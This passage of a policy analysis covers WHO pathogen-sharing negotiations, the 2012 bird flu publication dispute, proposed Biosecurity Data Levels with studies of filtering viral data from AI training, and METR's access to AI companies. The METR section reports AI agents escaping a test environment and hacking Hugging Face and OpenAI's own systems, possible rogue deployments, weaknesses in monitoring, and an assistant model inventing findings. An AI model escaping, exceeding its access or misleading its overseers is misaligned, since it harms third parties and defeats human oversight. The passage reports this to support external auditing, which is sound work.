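| Benefit-sharing contract | Manufacturers sign before they get access | Before access, afterwards or not at all, depending on the route |

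Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026) give the most detailed account of both in *WHO*, another Third World Network report. The network opposes the EU's model, which may influence its descriptions.

### Analysis without downloads

Under the federated model, a researcher logs in to the WHO hub, which works as a trusted research environment. The hub sends the request to the countries that hold the relevant sequences, the analysis runs on those countries' computers, and the researcher receives the results. The countries keep custody of their sequences throughout, according to the African proposal quoted in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

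The EU and others have objected that this could be slow. The Africa Group answers that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure, a project covering 22 countries, already works in a similar way and can respond to a query in about 5 to 30 minutes. The basic technology therefore exists, but the European project deals with human genomes. A typical question there might be how many patients carry a certain mutation, and each country can count its own patients and send back a number. Building a family tree of a virus requires comparing sequences from different countries with one another, which is harder if the sequences cannot leave the countries that hold them.

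Vaccine design poses a more basic difficulty, because the result a company needs to make an mRNA vaccine is the sequence of the viral protein that the vaccine will copy. A system that releases results but not sequences cannot serve that company unless the contributing country makes an exception. The download block would therefore mainly restrict academic researchers, who have no vaccines to share, and getting manufacturers to share theirs would depend on the contract.

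Countries could also add their own terms, which users would have to accept before seeing any results. If many did, they would recreate the patchwork of national permits that Article 12 is meant to replace. The proposal would be stronger if every country had to use the same terms.

The model appeals to countries with few laboratories and little computing power, whose scientists often send data abroad because they cannot store or analyse them at home. An African delegate told Shashikant and Ramakrishnan that existing arrangements favour countries that already have this capacity. National databases would help other countries build it, but someone has to pay for the servers and staff, and the Africa Group says its plan depends on outside funding.

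### Anonymous users

The case for the hybrid model is that it matches what scientists already do. Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that campaigns for a stronger pandemic treaty, points out that scientists shared sequences from recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks on a range of platforms. Finch supports the hybrid model provided benefit-sharing is enforceable and permanent identifiers let people trace how the data are used.

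The Bundibugyo virus outbreak of May 2026 is the hybrid model's best example so far. The Ugandan-led team that first sequenced the virus chose Pathoplexus's restricted setting, then made the data fully open after a journal published its paper, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume*. The arrangement protected the scientists' credit with little harm to public health. It did not secure treatments or vaccines for Uganda, and access to these is the part of the bargain that negotiators cannot agree on.

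The hybrid model has three routes, called red, orange and green. On the red route, a user signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting a sample or sequence. On the orange route, the user promises to sign one later. This resembles the emergency rule in the EU's Nagoya regulation, except that the orange route has no deadline and no penalty for breaking the promise. On the green route, which Shashikant and Ramakrishnan describe as the EU's preference, the user owes no benefits.

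A country that insists on the red route to get benefits may still not get them. Once a virus crosses a border, a neighbour may share almost the same sequence on the green route, and a company then has no reason to sign anything. Anonymous databases make this worse because WHO would have no list of the companies that downloaded the sequence.

Developing countries therefore want every database in the system to register its users. In *IGWG6 CSO Letter to EU*, campaign groups point out that EU countries already submit sequences to GISAID, which requires registration and an access agreement, and that the EU has publicly supported GISAID. This counts against the claim that registration prevents research, but it does not prove that registration should be compulsory everywhere. GISAID's disputes with its users show that whoever controls the logins has a lot of power, so a compulsory system would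 need published rules and an independent appeals process.

Both sides appear to accept permanent identifiers, which are codes that let a reader find the exact database record a scientist used. They help with giving credit and checking results. They are less useful for tracking a company that doesn't want to be tracked, because the code is attached to the database record, and anyone can copy the genetic sequence into a new file without it.

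### Who has to sign a contract

A group of more than 80 developing countries proposed draft standard contracts in December 2025. They want the terms settled before the next emergency, as in the flu framework, and accepted by everyone who receives a sample or sequence. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September talks made this demand. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, did not want to rely on ad hoc negotiations during a pandemic. Caribbean governments had already told the July session that they were among the last to get COVID-19 vaccines because they had little money to spend.

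The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". Indonesia is right that contracts are normal. Drug companies sign them with every supplier, and rich governments signed them to secure COVID-19 vaccines.

The practical dispute is over companies that refuse to sign a contract with WHO. The EU's draft of October 2025, also published by the EEAS, defines a participating manufacturer as one that has "willingly entered into" such a contract. The South Centre, a think tank for developing countries, objects in *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025) that this would let companies without a contract use the system's samples and sequences without promising anything. Its later paper, *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026),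 suggests that countries' duty to share should begin only once a minimum number of manufacturers have joined.

That condition would protect countries from sharing their viruses in return for benefits that never arrive. But if too few companies signed, there could be no duty to share at all, and companies that could get sequences elsewhere would have little reason to sign quickly.

### Collecting when products are sold

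Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit group that works on access to medicines, thinks the negotiators are using the wrong means to get companies to share supplies. Its note for the September session, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), proposes that any company seeking to register or sell a pandemic vaccine, treatment or test in a member country should first have to show a binding agreement with WHO on sharing supplies. This requirement would apply whether or not the company had used any samples or data from the system.

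James Love's note gives three reasons. Companies will often be able to get a pathogen without the system. Conditions that follow data from one user to the next make it harder for scientists to combine the data with other information, such as patient records or protein structures. And tracing which sequences contributed to a product is becoming impractical as companies design drugs with AI. A model trained on millions of viral sequences does not store them as separate records, so nobody could prove that one laboratory's upload led to a particular vaccine.

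The first reason is the most persuasive, because SARS-CoV-2 had reached dozens of countries within two months and any company could have found a local sample to sequence. Love adds that many countries have signed separate agreements to share pathogens outside the WHO system.

The argument about tracing is correct, but it weakens the developing countries' plan less than Love suggests. Their contracts would apply when somebody gets access, so a company that had logged in and accepted the terms would owe WHO a share of its production, and WHO would not have to prove which sequence ended up in the vaccine. Tracing matters mainly for companies that deny using the system, which are also the most likely to have obtained the virus elsewhere. AI also makes less difference when a vaccine copies a surface protein from one new virus, because it is usually obvious which virus that is, even if several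 laboratories have posted the same sequence.

Governments might not enforce KEI's plan. If a new coronavirus were filling hospitals in Europe and a company with an effective vaccine had not signed with WHO, regulators would have to keep the vaccine from their own citizens until the company agreed to send some of it abroad. Few health ministers would do that, and the company would know it. The threat to block a vaccine would be more believable if companies had to sign in ordinary times, perhaps as a condition of selling their existing vaccines. Love's draft rules this out because the duty applies only to products against the specific pathogen.

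Love acknowledges that governments and companies could ignore the duty, as they could under any version of the system, and that the plan needs enough countries to take part. Love says the governments opposed to the idea either don't want to enforce it or doubt that others would. The plan also depends on large markets such as the EU, because a company can easily do without customers in a small country. The United States is outside the agreement and would have no duty to check, but American companies would still need the contract to sell in countries that had that duty.

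Developing countries have answered part of this argument. When the November session opened, Pakistan, speaking for WHO's eastern Mediterranean region, responded to the view that manufacturers can get sequences anyway: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan added that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, insisted that access and benefits are inseparable.

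Pakistan makes a good point about timing, because a company that has to wait for a virus to spread loses its head start. But this leverage, like that of a Nagoya permit, is strongest in the first days of an outbreak, when withholding a sequence does the most harm.

Developing countries have a stronger reason to be wary of KEI's plan. They would have to share openly at once and trust regulators in rich countries to collect the benefits later. Many rich countries bought far more COVID-19 vaccine than they needed while other countries went without. Countries such as Indonesia would be giving up control over access, the only part of the bargain they can enforce themselves, in return for a promise that others would have to keep.

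Love writes, however, that the sales rule could operate alongside registration, permanent identifiers and access contracts. Countries could keep their contracts for companies that come to the system early and use the sales rule to cover those that got the virus elsewhere. The EU would probably find this hard to accept, since it opposes standard contracts and would have to do much of the enforcing.

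## Limits on misuse: the 2012 bird flu papers and Biosecurity Data Levels

Consent rules and vaccine contracts are based on the assumption that users should get the data once they accept the terms. A small amount of pathogen research, however, raises the concern that a user might start a pandemic with it. The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2011, when a US advisory board wanted some details removed from two bird flu papers before publication.

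### Two papers on bird flu

By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams found that altered versions of the virus could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. Health agencies had good reason to want the results, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way, but the papers also described how the teams had produced the altered viruses.

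The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review the manuscripts. The board voted unanimously to limit publication. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, asked the scientists and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It added that the government was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to those details.

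This was only a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) points out that the US health department had no authority over journals and had already failed once to sway a journal over a paper that raised security concerns. Although NIH had paid for the research, it did not learn that the work might be dangerous until the teams submitted their papers. By then the experiments were over, and only publication could still be controlled.

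Both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind.

### Why nobody could build the restricted channel

Someone now had to hold the missing passages and decide who could read them. In February WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and cut versions under tight security and concluded that removing passages from the papers was not workable. They gave mostly practical reasons in their report, which was reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). No system for restricted sharing existed, and governments would first have to agree on who qualified for access, who would run the system and who would be liable for a leak. The laboratories that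 needed the details were scattered around the world, which made secrecy difficult.

The group also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if experts could fill the gaps, so could those in the surveillance laboratories, and cutting the papers would have harmed public health less than the group feared.

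American law was a further obstacle because it left little room for a middle tier. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) traces this to a 1985 presidential directive, under which the government leaves basic research unrestricted unless national security requires classification. Classifying the flu papers would have kept them from most of the foreign laboratories watching for the virus. If the government had held the passages without classifying them, journalists could have requested them under freedom of information law, and the government might have had to release them.

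Export rules were another obstacle. American scientists can normally discuss basic research with foreigners without a licence, but only because they publish it openly. Harris (2016), a University of Maryland security researcher who advised a National Academies committee on the problem, explained that information cut from a paper could lose this exemption. A laboratory might then need a licence to show it to a scientist abroad, or even to a foreign colleague in the same building. Harris thought this might be useful, since a licence at least provides an orderly way to decide who sees the information.

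WHO was also worried about its flu framework, which was less than a year old. Some countries might object if they supplied viruses and were then refused the results under a rule meant to prevent misuse. They could then withhold the viruses that vaccine makers needed, which was a realistic fear because Indonesia had already refused to send samples.

### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It also received unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

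The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused immediately and directly, while the benefits would come slowly because existing surveillance could not spot such a virus in time.

By the time of the vote, the papers had changed, and part of the new evidence was secret, so outsiders cannot check how much it should have mattered. The board also could no longer choose to cut the manuscripts, because Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, had told it on legal advice that it had no authority to do so. The vote was therefore not a finding that the December request had been alarmist. Members on both sides still wanted a secure way to share sensitive findings, and the board urged the government to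 build one quickly.

NIH endorsed publication on 20 April. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was using export law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied for and received an export licence. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

*Nature*'s editors said that in future they would not consider cutting key details or limiting access to selected readers, while the editor of *Science* called for an international system to do that. A new US government policy for risky research allowed agencies to ask for voluntary cuts to papers, but by June 2017 no agency had reported doing so. By then the government had also removed the review of specific experiments from the board's duties.

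Withholding data is possible when everyone agrees. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a newly found toxin after the scientists agreed to remove its sequence. But such cases are rare. According to Harris, the government had sent the board only six manuscripts in more than a decade. Building and staffing a secure system for so few papers is hard to justify, which may be part of the reason nobody built one.

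### Sorting data by what an AI model could learn

AI has made the problem larger, because a model can learn from data sets that no human reader would find alarming. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose managing this with tiered access, where how much each user can access depends on how sensitive the data are. Michael Imperiale, one of the group, sat on the US board during the bird flu dispute.

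*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related paper by many of the same people, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. A data set's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it and how much that would help someone create a pandemic pathogen. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
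|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, including whether they might infect people | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
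| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness and resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Analysis inside a trusted research environment |
| 4 | What could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than they are in nature | Users who pass screening beforehand | As for level 3, with stricter identity checks and records |

Level 0 would contain the vast majority of biological data, because most biology has no bearing on pandemics and open data help scientists make discoveries and check one another's work. The rules would cover only newly created data. In 2012, NIH checked 785 of its projects on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and classed only 10 as being of concern, which suggests that dangerous projects are a small minority even in fields that sound risky.

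The proposal would, however, require big changes at some pathogen databases. Its examples for level 1 include ordinary sequences of viruses that infect complex organisms, which would cover most of the flu and coronavirus sequences that laboratories upload every day. GISAID already identifies its users, so it might need few changes. The open databases allow anonymous use and refuse data that need controlled access, so they would have to change their rules or stop accepting many new virus sequences.

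That may be intentional. Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's designers, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where downloads cannot be traced. But Pannu was speaking of data that pose meaningful risks, and a routine flu sequence probably doesn't. Moving ordinary sequences to level 0 would remove much of the proposal's harm to public health.

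### Who would assign the levels

In 2012 everyone who handled the bird flu papers had an interest in the outcome. Scientists and journals wanted to publish, and NIH both funded the research and staffed the board reviewing it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes giving the job of review to a new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics.

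The board would write rules specific enough for a scientist to apply without guessing. The rules might name the virus families, the kind of measurement and the quantity of data that put a project at each level. The scientist leading a project would classify its data before collecting any, probably with a simple online tool, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying projects. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

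Several of these features address known failures. NIH's committees for human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found their decisions difficult or impossible to appeal. Existing American rules on risky research mostly apply to people with government funding, while the proposed rules would also apply to private companies. Classifying data before the experiment would also avoid the problem of 2011, when NIH found out only at the end.

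But the published levels are broad descriptions, and the framework's designers call their examples preliminary. Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use "reasonably anticipated", a phrase they criticise in existing policy as too vague for non-experts. They expect the board to replace it with objective rules, but nobody has yet shown that such rules can be written. They also accept that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar, because otherwise a laboratory abroad could post the same kind of data openly.

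### What happens when a model never sees viral data

The case for controlling data depends on whether models need it. The first evidence comes from the models of some developers who have already left viral data out of training as a precaution. Pannu told Axios that these developers were making their best guess because no expert guidance existed.

ESM3, a protein-generating model, did worse on virus tasks when its makers left viral proteins out of its training data, but it lost little ability elsewhere. Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses after its makers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms.

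Other scientists later trained Evo 2 further on some of the missing data. It got better at predicting human virus sequences it had not seen, and at recognising coronavirus variants that evade immunity. On the second task it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the recovery was modest. Nobody could measure how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no version of Evo 2 trained on all the data to compare it with. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that even the original Evo 2 held some usable information about the excluded viruses.

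Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of models with the same design as ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3, and included viral proteins in the training data for only one model in each pair. They then used each model to rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and scored how well the rankings agreed with laboratory measurements on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

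Leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the largest model's average score by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viruses, but barely changed its scores on 186 other experiments. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viruses by 0.196 with viral data in the training set, but by only 0.071 without it. Withholding the data therefore removed nearly two-thirds of the benefit of a much bigger model, although this estimate is imprecise. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and for some other families the model was hardly worse.

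The loss was also easy to reverse. Further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the missing performance at a cost a private individual could afford, though larger models cost more. Further training on permitted data alone restored some of it.

Maiwald and colleagues tested one model design and trained each version only once. They measured how well the models predict properties of viruses, and no test has yet linked that to how much a model would help an attacker. Two of the team, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped design the Biosecurity Data Levels, so they had no obvious reason to make data exclusion look weak.

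Their result is a problem for developers who rely on leaving data out of training while the same data are on a public website. It is more encouraging for controlling the data themselves, because the models learned about a virus family mostly from that family's own sequences rather than from other families'. But the proposed controls would apply only to new data, so anyone could still retrain a model on the millions of virus sequences already online.

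The levels can therefore help only if models can learn something from future data that they cannot learn from today's public data. The designers of the levels think this will be functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus does. That is plausible, since such measurements are expensive and illness is hard to predict from a genetic sequence. But the designers acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do, and that the framework would need revision if models can generalise this far. Maiwald and colleagues did not test the assumption about functional data, because they removed sequences rather than functional measurements. That assumption is the one most worth testing before any government restricts data because of it.

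### Bringing the analysis to the data

The main safeguard for levels 3 and 4 is the trusted research environment, where researchers submit programs and receive only the results that pass a check. Health researchers have used such systems for years, usually under a set of rules called the Five Safes: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs.

OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study health records in England, is an example. Suppose a scientist wants to know whether patients on a certain drug were more likely to die of COVID-19.

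- **Safe people:** the operators first confirm who the scientist is and that they have the right training.
- **Safe projects:** they approve the study because its purpose is in the public interest.
- **Safe data:** the scientist works with records that carry no names, and only with the details the study needs.
- **Safe settings:** the program runs on a locked-down computer, so nobody can copy the records to a laptop.
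- **Safe outputs:** someone checks the results before release and might remove a row that describes only two patients, because a neighbour could recognise them.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* would adapt each rule to pathogens. Operators would reject projects with dangerous aims as well as frivolous ones, and check results for hazardous sequences or instructions as well as private details. Where possible, the system would store summaries calculated from the sequences instead of the sequences themselves.

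This would have solved only part of the problem in 2012. A trusted research environment suits a data set that is too large to memorise and from which the user needs an average or a trend. The bird flu dispute was about a few pages of text, which a scientist could read and remember. The system also needs an operator whom other countries trust, and participants at the Geneva meeting could not name one.

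AI training creates a different problem for this approach, because a checker can look over a table of results but cannot read through the billions of numbers in a trained model to see what it has learned. The proposal would therefore forbid users to take models trained on the most hazardous data out of the secure system. That is probably necessary, but a university that trained a useful model on such data could then run it only inside that system. The proposal acknowledges that existing environments have not handled training on this scale and are expensive to run. It calls on Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

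### Would the levels have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the framework but asks how it would have worked in early 2020. Within weeks of the first genome, laboratories were studying how the virus attached to human cells and which antibodies stopped it. Much of that work would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4.

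Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and recommended that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* says that policymakers should remove them for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". The blog post replies that in January 2020 nobody knew the outbreak would become a pandemic. A panel would have had to judge an unfamiliar virus with the same uncertainty, and it might not even have met by then.

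Biosecurity Data Levels would probably have affected the first SARS-CoV-2 genome least. It would have been at level 1 as an ordinary virus sequence, so test and vaccine designers might have had to log in but not wait for project approval. Moderna settled its vaccine design two or three days after the genome appeared, and a login would have added little time if registration was quick. The Chinese government's order not to publish had already caused a longer delay.

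But the objection is right about the later laboratory studies. The length of the delay depends largely on what counts as a significant outbreak. If the exception had started when WHO declared an international emergency, on 30 January, some data would have stayed restricted for up to three weeks after the genome's release. If it had started only when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, on 11 March, the delay would have been two months. Judging by the bird flu papers, a panel could take even longer to decide. The American board first reviewed them in October 2011 and gave its final advice at the end of March 2012, although it had only two papers to consider.

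An automatic trigger would be safer. For example, restrictions could lapse as soon as any government reported a cluster of human cases caused by a new virus, unless the board acted to keep them. The EU's Nagoya regulation similarly lets laboratories start work in an emergency and complete the permit paperwork later. Lifting data restrictions this way is riskier than issuing permits late, because nobody can recall a dangerous file once people have downloaded it.

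One compromise would be to lift the restrictions on levels 1 to 3 automatically and keep level 4 under review. Information about how a virus already behaves is of little use to an attacker while that virus is spreading anyway, but information about how to make it worse could still be dangerous. Even this compromise would have restricted useful research during COVID-19, when studies of mutations that evade immunity helped scientists judge new variants. A panel would still have to decide whether to release those studies, but it would have far fewer to review, and its decisions would not delay the first tests and vaccines.

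## METR's access to AI companies under three sets of terms

When AI developers let outsiders see their internal records, they usually do so under one-off contracts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has negotiated several such contracts. METR tests frontier AI models and informs the public about the risks they pose.

Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for its assessments but gets free use of AI companies' models, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (METR, *Updates*). Money is therefore not its main constraint, but it still depends on the companies for access.

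Three of METR's engagements in 2026 had very different terms, but in all three the companies had the right to redact non-public information from METR's public report.

| | Four-company pilot | Investigation at OpenAI | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Who went in | METR staff | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research | METR staff, equal to about two and a half people full-time |
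| What they saw | Each company's most capable internal models, with reasoning text; how the company used and monitored AI | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text; over 70,000 messages and files from the agents | Benchmark scores, training metrics, data on AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Who set the questions | METR, using one process for all four companies | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed seven questions beforehand | METR, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
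| What the company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Who could stop publication | Nobody, but a company could leave beforehand without the public knowing | Nobody, under the terms METR published | Nobody |

### The four-company pilot

In the pilot, METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

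METR assessed the companies over a fixed period instead of testing one model before its launch. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so an assessment timed to a launch can come too late.

After testing the models and reading what the companies gave it, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could repeat, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit its reports for approval.

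The pilot's weak point was that companies were allowed to leave without the public finding out. A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its information, even if it had read METR's private report and disliked the findings. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out.

METR offered silent exit partly to protect its relationships with the companies, some of which might have refused to join without it. That seems reasonable for a first trial. It would be much worse as a permanent rule, because the companies with the most alarming findings would have the most reason to leave, and the published reports would then make the industry look safer than it is.

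METR also began the report with a redaction summary, a short statement of how much the companies' cuts mattered. METR wrote that, apart from cuts noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it noted a cut only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed a number of details that supported its main claims. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety, which probably reduced the pressure on the weakest of them to improve.

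### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine what the agents had done.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the breach and describes its limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

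Not having the model was probably the most serious of these limits. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, which was a sensible precaution because the model had attacked another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents to that model. Without it, the investigators could not rerun the test to see whether the model would repeat the behaviour or what would have prevented it.

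In practice, OpenAI relaxed the listed limits on time and data. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised problems with the data. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could easily miss agents that knew about the attack but stayed out of it. When the investigators objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had been in contact with the others.

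The investigators could also estimate what was still missing, but only because OpenAI had separately given them the messages that the agents sent one another. They picked 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Outsiders can rarely measure what a company has left out. The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

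OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators were not to examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. These limits left out some of what the public most needed to know. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face. A separate exercise partly filled the gap. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

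By their last visit, the investigators were limited more by time than by data. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, so three people could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

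OpenAI also restricted the evidence the public could see. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning text, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR judged that nothing important to its conclusions was missing beyond the cuts marked in the text.

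Even so, the outsiders published more of the original evidence than OpenAI did. Forlini found that OpenAI's 37-page report included neither the exact instructions it had given the agents nor any real examples of their messages.

The published terms gave OpenAI no veto, but almost everything the investigators saw was non-public, so OpenAI could in principle have cut most of the report. The main protection was that OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, and a mostly redacted report would have embarrassed OpenAI.

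### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

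METR's staff interviewed researchers and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

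On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team became embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six team members received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

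METR had tried a smaller version of this in the spring, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic is also working with another outside evaluator, SecureBio, and with the consultancy Accenture. Goyal and colleagues see a range of possible arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have deep access, and at the other, many outside auditors have less access but more independence.

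The best argument for deep access comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR also read the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller number.

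METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also said that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report would have struggled to reach that second conclusion.

Anthropic could still limit what METR investigated. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it disclosed that the check had been dropped. But dropping a question protects a company better than redacting an answer, because the evaluator has no finding to describe.

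### METR's table of what it could not discuss

Under the approach to transparency in its 14 October 2026 statement on risk assessment, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. This protection is modest, because readers would still not learn what was redacted.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the items METR could not discuss as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

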